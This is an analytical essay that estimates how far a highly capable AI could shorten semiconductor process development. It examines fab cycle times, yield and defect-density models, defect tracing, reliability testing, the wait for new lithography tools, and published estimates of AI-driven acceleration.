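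Removing steps would probably save more time. Before EUV, the finest layers needed several rounds of patterning, and David Fried of the software company Coventor told Semiconductor Engineering that one such layer could take 60 operations. Lercel, speaking for the company that makes the scanners, expected EUV to cut the cycle time of a 7-nanometre process by at least a month. That saving needed a new machine, which took far longer to develop than any process that uses it. But some steps exist only because nobody has found a way to do without them, and a better engineer might find one using the machines the fab already has. Intel removed many wiring steps by moving the power lines to the back of the wafer. Each such change is itself a new process that engineers have to prove on wafers, so it uses up some earlier rounds to shorten later ones.

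Better airlocks, faster robots and chambers that heat or deposit more quickly would all require building and testing new hardware. Toolmakers have already saved some time by joining several chambers together, so that a wafer can go from deposition to etching without leaving the vacuum or queuing.

The minimum duration of a round therefore looks more like two to four weeks than four months, so the third premise is much weaker than the usual cycle times suggest. It still holds to some extent, because today's machines can't take a wafer through 1,900 steps in a day, regardless of how much money or intelligence is available.

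A shorter wafer run also makes fast thinking more valuable. In the earlier example, thinking took three of a round's 14 weeks, or 21%. If the ten weeks in the fab shrink to three, the round takes seven weeks and instant thinking saves 43%. Five rounds with instant thinking would then take 20 weeks instead of 55, and measurement would make up a quarter of that time. A company with a superhuman AI would therefore have much more reason than today's chipmakers to pay for spare machines and an uncrowded line.

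## Finding defects, raising yield and proving reliability

Getting a wafer through the fab sooner helps only if engineers can tell which of its chips work and why the others don't. Engineers also have to show that the chips will keep working for years, without waiting that long.

### Yield and defect density

Suppose that chip-killing defects land on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that a single one ruins a chip. The number of defects on a chip of area A then follows the Poisson distribution, and the yield Y is the chance that a chip has none:

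Y = e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a 1 cm² chip, about the size of a phone processor, yields 90%. An AI chip of 8 cm², close to the largest that a standard scanner can print in one exposure, yields 45%. If the defect density doubles to 0.2, the small chip yields 82% and the large one 20%. A process can therefore be good enough for phones well before it is good enough for AI chips.

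Real defects tend to cluster. Semiconductor Digest gives the formula that the American industry's 1997 roadmap adopted to allow for this:

Y = (1 + A × D/α)^(−α)

A high α means little clustering, according to a lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare. With an α of 2, the 8 cm² chip yields 51% instead of 45%, because several defects often land on the same chip, which leaves more chips without defects.

Designers also include spare circuits. *Embracing Chaos* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reports that Nvidia ships its A100 and H100 AI chips with about 10% of each chip disabled. If an 8 cm² chip could survive any one defect, its yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre would rise from 45% to 81%. The real gain is smaller because some parts of a chip have no spare.

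D counts only the defects that make a chip fail. A particle that would join two fine wires may do no harm between two wide ones. Yield models usually treat defects as round discs, but *Issues on the Size and Outline of Killer Defects* (Hess and Weiland, 1996) points out that most real defects have irregular outlines, and the outline affects which wires a defect can touch.

### How quickly defects fall

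The best public record of a ramp is for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, N5. In December 2019, during risk production, TSMC reported an average yield of 80% on a test chip. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, estimated the chip's area at 18 square millimetres and calculated 1.27 defects per square centimetre. Cutress (2020), in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*, reported that defect density was 0.10 to 0.11 per square centimetre by August 2020. The table adds two other published figures and the yields that the simple formula gives for each.

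| Process and date | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² chip | Yield of an 8 cm² chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N5, December 2019 | 1.27 | 28% | 0.004% |
| Intel 18A, 2024 | under 0.40 | over 67% | over 4% |
| TSMC N5, August 2020 | 0.10–0.11 | 90% | 43% |
| TSMC N7 (7-nanometre), three quarters into volume production | 0.09 | 91% | 49% |

N5's defect density fell to a twelfth in eight and a half months, halving about every ten weeks. A wafer took about three months to pass through the fab, so the engineers had time for fewer than three full passes in succession. TSMC may have collected the December data some months earlier, which would allow for one or two more. The engineers could remove most of the defects in so few passes because they worked on many causes at once and caught many of them at inspection, long before the wafers were finished. This is good evidence that much of the yield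 ramp does not require rounds of experiments to follow one another, contrary to what the physical-iteration argument assumes.

Progress slows as defects become rare, because each wafer then contains fewer examples to learn from. Engineers need to count about 1,500 defects under each recipe to have a good chance of noticing that a new recipe reduces defects by 10%. That takes two wafers per recipe at 1.27 defects per square centimetre but about 22 at 0.1, even without the variation between wafers that makes experiments harder to interpret.

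This may be why TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, names production volume and product variety as the main drivers of defect reduction. TSMC said that two quarters before mass production, its 2-nanometre process had fewer defects than the three previous generations at the same point, and that customers had taped out more designs for it. An AI could learn more from each failed chip, but a line that runs few wafers produces few failures to study.

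Figures for Intel's 18A process are harder to interpret. Intel's 2024 figure in the table comes from Sell's *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*. At that defect density, the 18A part of Panther Lake, the laptop processor that was the first 18A product, should have yielded at least 63%, given its area of about 1.14 cm². But Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive in 2025, says that yields were terrible when he arrived, according to 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026). Either the early figure came from easier test chips or many chips failed for reasons other than random defects. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* explains that a chip can be free of defects and still miss its speed or power target. It can also meet both targets and then fail burn-in, a stress test before sale.

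In May 2026 Tan said that 18A yields were improving by 7 to 8% a month (TrendForce, *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected*, 2026). He probably meant relative to the month before, since seven percentage points a month would take a yield from zero to 84% in a year. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*, reported 70% in November. As 快科技 notes, Tan did not say what kind of yield he meant. If he meant working chips of Panther Lake's size, the formula gives 0.31 defects per square centimetre. In July, TechSpot had reported an analyst firm's estimate of close to 0.1, which would give a yield of 89%. The 70% yield and the 0.1 estimate could both be right if about a fifth of the defect-free chips were too slow or used too much power.

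Slow transistors would probably be an easier problem for an AI than random particles. Engineers can often correct slow transistors by adjusting recipes, and the fab already has electrical measurements from every chip to guide them. To get rid of random particles, somebody has to find the machine they come from and clean it.

Intel may be learning faster still on its next process, 14A. In August 2026 David Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said that 14A's defects were falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nanometres, which entered production around 2011. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that Intel may count defects differently today than it did 16 years ago. TrendForce's *Intel CFO Says 14A Defect Reduction Fastest Since 22nm* (2026) says the real test will come with risk production, which Intel plans for the second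 half of 2027. If Zinsner is right, the speed of learning varies a good deal between processes at a single company, so the slower ones could have improved faster with the same kinds of machines.

### Light, electrons and sampling

Fabs look for defects with light and with electrons. An optical inspection tool sweeps light across the wafer and compares each chip with its neighbours, which should look identical. It can cover a wafer in about an hour, but its light has a wavelength of around 200 nanometres, so it can't show the shape of a 10-nanometre defect and detects only a slight change in the scattered light. If engineers make the tool more sensitive, it also picks up thousands of harmless rough spots.

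Electron beams can show details of a few nanometres. They also reveal some electrical faults, because a contact that doesn't reach the layer below charges up under the beam and looks brighter or darker than the others. But a beam reads the wafer point by point. A 300-millimetre wafer contains about 2.8 million billion squares 5 nanometres wide. At 100 million squares a second, one beam would need nearly 11 months to cover the wafer, and a tool with 25 beams would need almost two weeks. An optical tool can use squares 50 nanometres wide, so it has 100 times fewer to read, and it reads many at once. Fabs therefore use light to search whole wafers and electrons to examine chosen spots.

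Even optical inspection is too slow to use on every wafer at every layer. At an hour per wafer per layer, inspecting one lot of 25 wafers through 80 layers would occupy a tool for 2,000 hours, or nearly three months. Fabs instead inspect a wafer or two from some lots after some of the layers. If a machine goes wrong between inspections, it keeps damaging wafers until the next sampled lot is inspected.

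Patel and Ahmad estimate that fabs spend more than $20 billion a year on process control, which is mostly inspection and measurement. Yet they write that the uncertainty of the measuring tools sometimes takes up more than a quarter of the error a layer can tolerate. Two tools of the same model can differ so much that fabs use each only for certain layers.

An AI could work out each tool's bias, combine overlapping measurements and choose which wafers to inspect, but it would still have no data on areas that no tool had inspected. For example, Unoh Kwon of SK hynix warned at an industry conference that memory made of up to 20 stacked chips can hide defects from conventional inspection, according to *AI Is Both the Problem and the Solution Driving Semiconductor Manufacturing Forward* (2026).

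### From a defect to its cause

Engineers usually trace a defect in roughly this order:

1. An inspection tool lists the position of everything unusual on the wafer.
2. An electron microscope takes close-up pictures of some of these spots, and software or engineers sort them into types, such as particles, scratches and missing contacts.
3. Engineers compare the positions with those from earlier inspections. If a defect is absent after layer 20 and present after layer 24, something in between caused it.
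4. They look for a pattern on the wafer, such as a curved scratch from a polisher, and for a machine that all the bad wafers have in common.
5. If the cause is still unclear, they cut out a thin slice with an ion beam and examine it in a stronger microscope that can identify the chemical elements in it.
6. They test the suspected cause, for example by sending a blank wafer through a chamber and counting the particles it picks up.

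An AI could do the third and fourth steps almost instantly, because they use only stored data. Cutting and examining a sample can take a day or more, as can testing a chamber. Better reasoning would help most by making some of those physical checks unnecessary.

Stored data alone often can't show which machine caused a failure. Suppose six lots fail, the process has 1,900 steps, and each step has four chambers that share the work at random. The chance that all six lots went through the same chamber at a given step is 4 × (1/4)^6, or about one in 1,000. Across 1,900 steps, this would happen by chance at about two of them. An AI that only looked for chambers shared by all six lots would therefore find the faulty chamber and about two others.

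More failed lots would solve the problem, since with 12 almost no chance matches remain. Knowledge of the machines can solve it with fewer. If the pictures show bits of metal and only one of the three suspect chambers handles metal, the engineer can stop looking. A superhuman AI would have a clear advantage over statistical software here because it would know what each machine can and cannot do to a wafer, and it could need half as many ruined lots to reach the same answer.

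### What AI has done so far

In virtual metrology, software predicts a measurement from the sensor readings of the machine that processed the wafer. Every wafer then gets an estimate, and only a few need a real measurement. Jones and Abbas's review of 25 papers on AI in fabs includes a network that predicted the alignment between layers from 18 inputs recorded on 2,000 wafers. Another project used 151 sensors on seven machines at the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics. The sensor readings correlated with the measurements, but this is far from enough to replace them.

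Results on faults are mixed. One network in the review used equipment log files to detect failed set-ups of an ion implanter's beam and caught 65% of them. Another detected abnormal sensor readings during a 150-second recipe and scored 95% on a measure that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. A third project analysed three months of production data to find the causes of low yield and reported a 27.2% improvement in yield at the final test. A rise that large suggests the starting yield was poor. Jones works at Intel as a data scientist, so he has an interest in the field, but he writes about it cautiously.

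The review's main objection, which matters a great deal for new processes, is that a fab gets the training data only after it has processed the wafers. Jones and Abbas write that by the time the fab has enough data, it may already be in full production and have other methods that work. The networks in the review mostly learned from the data of one fab or one machine, whereas an AI with a good understanding of physics and of earlier processes would need fewer examples.

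For years, software has also done the tedious job of sorting defect images. A related network in the review cleaned up noisy electron microscope images about as well as a commercial system. This could speed up inspection, because a microscope that needs a quarter of the electrons per image can take images four times as fast. But a network trained on normal lines may hide the defect engineers are looking for by making a broken line look intact.

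When Jones and Abbas wrote, research had not yet produced an AI that both detected a fault and corrected the machine. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries has since put AI in charge of more of this work. Hui Peng Koh, a vice-president there, told the 2026 conference that the company's system continuously monitors measurements and sometimes catches problems hours or days before they would appear in finished products. For products that the fab makes only a few times a year, the company adds virtual measurements from process models and old records. The system can't learn from these about a fault that the models leave out. TSMC also uses generative AI to fine-tune process settings, according to SemiWiki. Neither company has said how much yield it gained.

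SemiAI, a South Korean start-up, makes the boldest claim. Its chief executive, Ji Tae-kwon, who has worked at Intel, Samsung and SK hynix, said that its software had formed and tested more than 3 million hypotheses on data from thousands of wafers in four hours, and that people would have needed months (이, 2026, *반도체 제조 공정에 AI 적용… 불량 원인 몇 시간이면 찾죠*). Ji is selling the software and plans to raise money next year, and the seven chip companies that have it are still trying it out.

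"Tested" here means compared with stored data. If each wrong hypothesis had a one in 1,000 chance of passing, 3 million of them would leave 3,000 false causes to check. Ji says the software looks for causes as well as correlations, and learns partly from a simulated fab built on his knowledge of the process. He gave no figure for how many of its explanations proved correct. The company plans for engineers to approve each proposed improvement before anyone tries it, and the trial will still use wafers.

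Finding the cause of a fault in hours instead of days would be very valuable in production. TechSpot puts the output of Intel's two 18A sites at about 30,000 wafers a month, so a fault that affected all of them would spoil about 1,000 wafers for every day it went unexplained. During development the gain is smaller. If engineers wait five weeks for a result, spend four days explaining it and then wait two weeks to confirm the explanation, instant analysis saves about 8% of the time. It saves much more if the engineers would otherwise have guessed wrong and had to repeat the cycle.

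### Proving that a failure is rare

Patel and Ahmad write that a modern chip can have 100 billion contacts and connections between its layers, and that one missing contact can make the chip fail unless there is a spare. Some contacts go missing at random, as the EUV photon counts showed, so engineers need to know whether a contact fails once in a billion times or once in a trillion.

If contacts fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures among n of them is (1 − p)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−np) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, engineers need this chance to be no more than 5%:

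e^(−np) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

Showing that fewer than one contact in 10 billion fails therefore requires testing 30 billion contacts without a failure, or about 47 billion if one fails. Even a superhuman AI could not reduce these numbers if counting failures were the only evidence.

If contacts are 40 nanometres apart, 30 billion of them fit on half a square centimetre of wafer. An electron beam scanning 100 million pixels a second could inspect them all in a little over five hours. But contacts fail at different rates near the edge of the wafer, in crowded patterns or when the scanner is slightly out of focus. Checking 100 combinations of these conditions separately would take the same beam 22 days.

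Test structures are much faster. Engineers can wire a million contacts in a row, so that current flows only if all of them work. Thirty thousand such chains contain the required 30 billion contacts, and an electrical tester could check them in five minutes at a hundredth of a second per chain. The chains need wiring above and below the contacts, which takes a short loop of several steps. Chain tests also miss contacts that are only partly open. One contact with ten times the normal resistance raises the chain's resistance by less than a thousandth of a percent, yet it may burn out after a year of use. In a chain of 100 contacts, it would raise the resistance by 9%, but engineers would have to measure 300 million chains.

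Improving how engineers infer failure rates can save far more measurement than improving how they count failures. Engineers can print contacts with deliberately too little light, so that one in a million fails, and see about 100 failures among 100 million contacts. They repeat this at several light levels and extrapolate to estimate the failure rate at the normal level. Each measurement then needs 1/300 as many contacts as a direct test at the normal level.

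The extended curve is accurate only if the theory behind it is right. In the earlier example of a hole that absorbs 100 photons on average and fails below 50, the Poisson distribution gives one failure in 85 million. A bell curve with the same average and spread gives one in about 4.5 million, nearly 20 times too many. An AI that understood the physics would choose the right curve, but it still could not rule out a cause of failure that the curve leaves out, such as a rare clump in the resist that blocks one hole in 5 billion whatever the light level. Finding such a cause would require testing billions of contacts directly.

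### Testing ten years of use in six weeks

Chips also have to last. Insulators break down, metal atoms drift along the wires and transistors slowly need more voltage to switch on. Engineers speed up this ageing with heat, using the same exponential law that governs chemical reactions. If the energy barrier is E, ageing at a high test temperature is faster than in normal use by the factor

e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

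where k is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a typical barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, going from 55°C to 125°C gives a factor of about 78. A standard test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, then represents almost nine years of use. Extra voltage speeds up ageing further.

A common industry standard tests 77 chips from each of three lots and allows no failures. If all 231 pass, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 1.3% would fail in nine years. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, up to 1,300 could still fail in that time. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 would fail requires testing 30,000 chips without a failure.

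For some kinds of failure, testing more chips can replace testing for longer. If chips fail at a constant rate, testing 2,310 of them for 100 hours gives as much information as testing 231 for 1,000 hours. But wear builds up over time, so an insulator that breaks down after 800 hours of stress will pass a 100-hour test no matter how many chips are tested.

Testing at 150°C instead of 125°C would cut the 1,000 hours to 300, but only if every kind of wear has an energy barrier of 0.7 electronvolts. A mechanism with a barrier of 0.3 speeds up only sixfold at 125°C, so the standard test covers less than nine months of normal use for that mechanism, and the shorter, hotter test would cover less than five. Heat can also cause damage that never happens in normal use, or miss damage that does. For example, mechanical stress opens holes in copper wires fastest at moderately high temperatures and more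 slowly at higher ones.

Engineers can also save time by measuring how the chips wear instead of waiting for them to fail. If the voltage needed to switch on a transistor shifts in proportion to time to the power 0.2, four days of measurements are enough to predict the shift after nine years. If the exponent is 0.25, the real shift will be about 40% larger than predicted. An AI that could measure many transistors at several temperatures would determine the exponent and the barrier more precisely than today's tests. It probably couldn't calculate them from first principles with current methods. Errors of 0.1 electronvolts are common in density functional theory, and a barrier of 0.6 electronvolts instead of 0.7 would reduce the factor of 78 to 42.

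A customer could ask for a shorter reliability test. An AI company that expects to replace its chips after three years might accept a test that represents three years at 55°C, which takes only 340 hours. However, AI chips tend to run hot. If they normally run at 85°C, testing at 125°C speeds up aging only about tenfold, so representing three years of use would take 2,700 hours unless engineers also raised the voltage. A company with spare machines can also tolerate some failures, which a carmaker cannot.

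Shortening the tests is risky because even the full ones miss problems. TSMC's spun-on glass passed every reliability test in development and failed in volume production. A mistake in a reliability test can put millions of faulty chips in customers' hands before anyone notices, whereas a mistake in an experiment wastes one round.

Fewer defects should also mean longer-lasting chips. I-Connect007 cites a finding that chip reliability is correlated with the yield of the wafers the chips came from. A likely reason is that a defect slightly too small to make a chip fail may still weaken it. An AI with each wafer's full inspection history could hold back working chips that sat next to failed ones, or send them for a longer burn-in. This would catch some weak chips early without changing the 1,000-hour test.

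Companies can run reliability tests while the ramp continues, so a successful test may add no time. A failed test can delay the ramp by months, because engineers have to find the cause, make new wafers and restart the 1,000-hour test. An AI that made failures less frequent would save more time than one that cut the test from six weeks to four.

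## Waiting for new manufacturing tools

All the time savings described so far assume that the fab already has the machines it needs. The fourth premise of the physical-iteration argument is that a new process often needs a machine that nobody has finished inventing. While a team waits for that machine, fewer or faster rounds of experiments save it no time. Lithography scanners are the best test of this premise because they limit how fine a chip's features can be and ASML publishes many of the relevant dates.

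### How a new scanner enters a process

A new kind of scanner goes through several stages before it prints chips for sale:

1. The toolmaker builds an early version for research and ships it to a customer in pieces.
2. Engineers from both companies put it back together in the customer's fab and get it running.
3. The customer runs acceptance tests. van Gerven (2025), in *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, explains that these check whether the machine meets the contract's terms for performance, accuracy and speed in fab-like conditions.
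4. Engineers print test patterns, measure them, and use the results to calibrate the scanner and the software that corrects its masks.
5. They match the scanner to the others in the fab, so that a layer printed on one machine lines up with a layer printed on another.
6. The fab approves the scanner for production, one layer at a time.

Meanwhile, suppliers have to adapt the materials. Light that arrives in a wider cone stays in focus over a smaller range of heights. This range, the depth of focus, shrinks with the square of the numerical aperture, so going from an aperture of 0.33 to 0.55 cuts it to 36% of what it was. The resist then has to be thinner, so it absorbs fewer photons, which makes random printing failures more likely. A thinner resist also protects the wafer less during etching. Resist makers can do some of this work in advance, but they need the new scanner to confirm that a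 resist works.

### High-NA EUV, from first order to production

High-NA EUV scanners, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55, are the most recent generation. HotHardware's *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* puts their finest practical pitch for a single exposure at about 16 nanometres, compared with 26 on the older EUV machines.

In January 2022 ASML (2022) announced that Intel had placed the first order for the production model, the EXE:5200. The companies expected it to print more than 200 wafers an hour and to enter manufacturing in 2025. A slower research model, the EXE:5000, came first and began shipping in 2023, according to TrendForce's *ASML Confirms First High-NA EUV EXE:5200 Shipment, Reportedly Prepping for Intel’s 14A* (2025). Intel finished installing the first one at its Oregon research site in 2024.

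ASML shipped the first production machine, by then called the EXE:5200B, in early April 2025. The *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report for 2025 gives its speed as 175 wafers an hour, which is 60% faster than the research model but slower than the companies had announced in 2022. Intel had completed acceptance testing by mid-December. It probably received that first machine, because it was the first company to pass the tests. If so, installation and testing took about eight months. The Samsung engineer's figures for EUV scanners in general imply three to four months for installation, so a new model probably takes about twice as long as a familiar one.

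Intel had planned to try High-NA on products made with its 18A process in 2025, and ASML had predicted in its annual report that volume production would come in 2027. In July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel was already using the scanner in volume production for certain layers of some Panther Lake processors. In September, ASML (2026) and Intel said that High-NA scanners had processed more than a million wafers, up from about 400,000 at the end of 2025, and that alignment, speed and availability met Intel's expectations. Both companies benefit if the machine looks successful, and nobody else has published figures from Intel's production line.

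High-NA EUV therefore took about three years to get from the first research machine to partial production. The older EUV platform took about five, from its introduction in 2013 to ASML's first shipment of a system for volume production in 2018. The High-NA scanner shares much of its design with the older one, which probably explains part of the improvement. But Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, says the whole project took almost ten years of work before the production model met its full specification.

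Panther Lake is a fairly easy test of High-NA scanners. Intel has approved both kinds of scanner for the layers in question, so 18A doesn't need High-NA. The chips are better evidence that the machine is reliable enough for a factory than of what its finer resolution can do. Intel's 14A process, due to enter risk production in 2027, will be a harder test. The longer masks that would let High-NA scanners print large processors without stitching also aren't available yet, although Intel has been pushing for them for more than three years.

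### Processes that did not wait

Intel started making chips on 18A before High-NA was ready for production. According to HotHardware, TSMC and Samsung kept the older EUV scanners for their first 2-nanometre processes and printed the finest layers in several exposures. On ASML's July 2026 results call, an analyst mentioned that TSMC had called High-NA machines too expensive. ASML's managers replied that the machines would save customers money once they matured, as the first EUV scanners had (Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

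These cases are evidence against the fourth premise, at least for recent nodes. Chipmakers avoid the wait by planning each process around machines they can already buy, so the tool delay in the formula for development time is close to zero.

Development rounds take longer without High-NA lithography tools. ASML (2026) reported in April that some customers expect High-NA to replace three masks with one and cut the steps involved from 100 to 10. If a wafer goes through 1,900 steps in 120 days, each step takes an average of an hour and a half, including queues, so 90 extra steps add almost six days. Five such layers would add four weeks to each full pass, or about three and a half days on a line as fast as the one Rapidus hopes for, where a priority lot takes 15 days. The customers were presumably describing the layers that would benefit most, so the usual saving will be smaller.

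A superhuman AI could make chipmakers wait for tools again. ASML expects High-NA to serve three or four nodes. At one node every two and a half years, that is eight to ten years, about as long as High-NA took to develop. If AI doubled the pace of process development but not toolmaking, chipmakers would use up those nodes in four or five years and then have to wait for the next machine. So the fourth premise matters more as AI gets better at the rest of process development, unless AI speeds up toolmaking too.

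### What intelligence could speed up in toolmaking

A lot of toolmaking is computer work. Engineers design the optics and mechanics, simulate them, and write the software that keeps the finished machine in focus and aligned. ASML already uses AI for some of this. Its finance chief writes in *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* that AI is helping to bring new products to market sooner. ASML's *Financial performance* says that a language model from Mistral AI, a French company in which ASML owns about 11%, helps with programming ASML's systems. Neither document gives a figure for the time saved.

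Some of the delay is organisational. In the annual report, Fouquet says ASML's engineers want to spend their time on engineering "without being hampered by slow process flows". In January 2026 the company announced a reorganisation that could remove a net 1,700 jobs, mostly in leadership. An AI that did the design work in one place, with no waiting for meetings or signatures, would avoid much of this delay without new equipment.

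AI could also help find faults in new tools. A scanner that misses its alignment target may have a warm mirror, a vibrating pump or an error in its control software, and its sensors record a great deal of evidence. An AI that could analyze all of that evidence at once, along with the history of every earlier scanner, might cut weeks of installation to days. How much of Intel's eight months went on such problems isn't public.

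An AI could do much less to speed up mirror production. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so a scanner uses mirrors in a vacuum instead of lenses. Each mirror's surface must be accurate to within a small fraction of a nanometre. The German company Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, achieves this by repeatedly polishing and measuring each mirror. This is much like the learning cycle in a fab, and an AI could reduce the number of rounds by choosing better corrections. But the polishing machine's speed would still limit how fast each round removes material.

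Some tests also have to wait until the machine is complete. Gas trapped in cables, glue and metal surfaces leaks into the vacuum for days and can leave a film on the mirrors. Heavy stages carry the wafer and the mask back and forth at high speed, which can make a part vibrate even if it passed every test by itself. Vibration is much easier to simulate than etching because the equations are well known, so an AI could probably catch many vibration faults before anyone built the machine.

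Optics also have long lead times. In 2025 ASML expected weak demand for immersion scanners, the older machines that print through a layer of water, and told Zeiss, which makes their lenses, to prepare for fewer orders. Demand then rose, and shipments were low for the first half of 2026. A better forecast might have prevented the lens shortage, but once it began, better reasoning could not have produced the missing lenses within a month.

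### ASML's output and assembly times

ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 of the older, low-NA EUV scanners, and it expects to sell four or five High-NA scanners this year. The 65 is a yearly figure, though at least one online post also gives it as quarterly output. ASML sold only 86 new lithography machines of every kind in the second quarter.

ASML plans to make about 85 low-NA machines in 2027 and is studying whether to make 110 in 2028. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* that the company expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in both years and is looking at a larger expansion.

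ASML's plans suggest that it can assemble a scanner in less than the four to five months the Samsung engineer gives. By Little's law, if assembly takes four and a half months and ASML finishes 65 machines a year, about 24 are under construction at any time. To finish 85 a year with the same 24 places, ASML would have to cut assembly to 3.4 months, and to finish 110 it would have to cut assembly to 2.7 months. Fouquet said on the July call that ASML could reach both totals in its existing clean rooms. Dassen said the ways to do this include shortening assembly and moving prototypes and research machines out of the "cabins", the enclosed spaces where ASML builds its scanners. Freed cabins would provide part of the increase, so assembly time would not have to fall quite as much as this calculation implies.

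Extra scanners matter more for chip output than for process development, since chipmakers would surely supply their own research lines first. But ASML is moving prototypes of machines that future processes will depend on. Dassen said ASML would find another place for them, and Fouquet said High-NA supply would not suffer. If the move does delay the prototypes, the rush to make more of today's scanners will slow the next generation.

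### Ways around the wait

One reply to the fourth premise is that some of the biggest recent advances needed no new generation of scanner. TSMC's gate-all-around transistors and Intel's power wiring on the back of the wafer are two examples. An AI might find many more such ideas, since human engineers have had time to try only a few of them.

This reply defeats the premise only if a chipmaker can get several full nodes in a row out of existing kinds of machine, not just existing kinds of scanner. A process that uses an old scanner may still need new etchers or deposition chambers, which also go through prototypes and acceptance tests. Each new trick also usually adds steps, so the rounds would get longer. A few good nodes would still be valuable, because they would give toolmakers time to finish the next scanner.

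The best-documented reply is that chipmakers can upgrade the machines they already have instead of waiting for new ones. ASML's NXE:3800E, its main low-NA scanner, prints 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model, and ASML has upgraded machines already in customers' fabs to that specification. In April it raised the figure to 230. The next model should reach 260 in about 2028, and ASML expects a more powerful light source to allow 330 by 2031. Customers spent €3.29 billion on servicing and upgrades in the third quarter of 2026. In a July interview for ASML (2026), Dassen said that many of the upgrades are "software led" and take little machine time.

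A faster scanner helps process development mainly by shortening queues. In the earlier example, where a development line's only scanner was busy 90% of the time, each lot's visit took nearly four hours. If the line started the same number of wafers with a 37% faster scanner, the scanner would be busy only 65% of the time and a visit would take about 46 minutes. Over 30 to 35 visits, that would save about four days per round, nearly as much time as adding a second scanner for $150 million. However, a fab short of capacity might use the free time to process wafers for sale.

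It is less clear how much of the gain software can provide. The jump from the previous model to 220 wafers an hour came largely from hardware, including a stronger light source, a new wafer handler and faster stages. ASML has not published how much speed the software-led upgrades add by themselves. To replace a new generation of scanner, those upgrades would also have to do more than speed up printing, because a faster low-NA machine still can't print a 16-nanometre pitch in one exposure. Better alignment would count, since it lets designers put features closer together. Dassen said that customers have in effect paid ASML for speed and received better alignment and image quality free, so sales figures give little idea of what those improvements are worth.

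Adding robots is a different kind of reply, because the AI considered here has only the machines that fabs already own. The Samsung engineer doubts that humanoid robots would add much inside a fab, where machines already do nearly everything except maintenance and repairs. That objection applies less to scanner assembly, which still depends heavily on skilled people. Robots as skilled as ASML's best technicians could work through the night in every cabin, and ASML could open new cabins without spending years training staff.

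The case for robots depends on whether a shortage of skilled workers limits assembly, and ASML's account suggests that other things do. When an analyst asked in July what it would take to add capacity, Dassen talked about cabins, assembly time and parts that suppliers need a long time to make. He did not mention a shortage of technicians. Robots might still shorten assembly, but they would have to avoid adding particles or misaligning a mirror, and the scanners they built would have to pass the same acceptance tests as any other. They may be more useful at suppliers such as Zeiss, if people still load, measure and move the mirrors between rounds of polishing. If polishing itself takes most of the time, robots would help only by running more polishing machines in parallel, which would produce more mirrors each year but would not finish the first set for a new scanner any sooner.

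## Estimates of the overall speed-up

Published estimates of how much AI could speed up the chip industry range from a modest gain to progress that keeps accelerating. They assume different kinds of AI and measure different things, and none measures the calendar time needed to develop a process.

The most optimistic figure comes from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which gives about a 65% chance that, if AI does all the research, better chip technology alone would make AI progress accelerate. The Samsung engineer expects AI to make chip output grow only 20 to 30% faster. Chen (2026), who designs AI chips at Tenstorrent, calls it credible in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that cycles will fall to a third of their present length.

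| Source | What the AI does | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | All research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Chance that each gain in AI capability would come faster than the last, through better chips alone | About 65% |
| The Samsung engineer | All office work done on a computer, at ten times human speed | Rise in the growth rate of chip output over two to three years | 20–30% |
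| Chen | Not specified | Time to develop a chip | One third of today's |

### Doublings of chips per doubling of research

Davidson and colleagues measure the returns to research with r, the number of times output doubles when cumulative research doubles. Cumulative research is all the work ever put into the problem. For chips, output is the computing power that a dollar buys.

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, meaning that output more than doubles when cumulative research doubles. Suppose that 200 units of research have produced 20 units of output, and that a tenth of the output goes back into research. Cumulative research then grows by 2 units, or 1%. At 400 units, 1% growth takes 4 units, which requires an output of 40. If output has reached 50 instead, research grows by 1.25% and the next doubling comes sooner.

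In symbols, let K be cumulative research, and let AI do all of it, at a rate proportional to output:

dK/dt = c × K^r

Here c is a constant. Each doubling of K takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so every doubling takes the same time if r = 1, and each takes an eighth as long as the one before if r = 4. With r = 4, if the first doubling took eight years, the second would take one year, the third six or seven weeks, and all the rest together about a week.

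Four is roughly where Davidson and colleagues end up for chips, in these steps:

1. Historically, doubling all the inputs to hardware research has doubled computing per dollar about five times, so r is about 5.
2. AI supplies only the thinking. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to 3.
3. Better chips let a company train a more capable AI as well as run more copies of it. This roughly doubles r, to 6.
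4. The easy discoveries go first, which lowers r to perhaps 4.

They then make a further, unquantified cut in deference to experts who think the current kind of chip is approaching its limits. They still consider r "comfortably above 1". They describe the 65% as very rough, and it leaves out regulation and other human obstacles.

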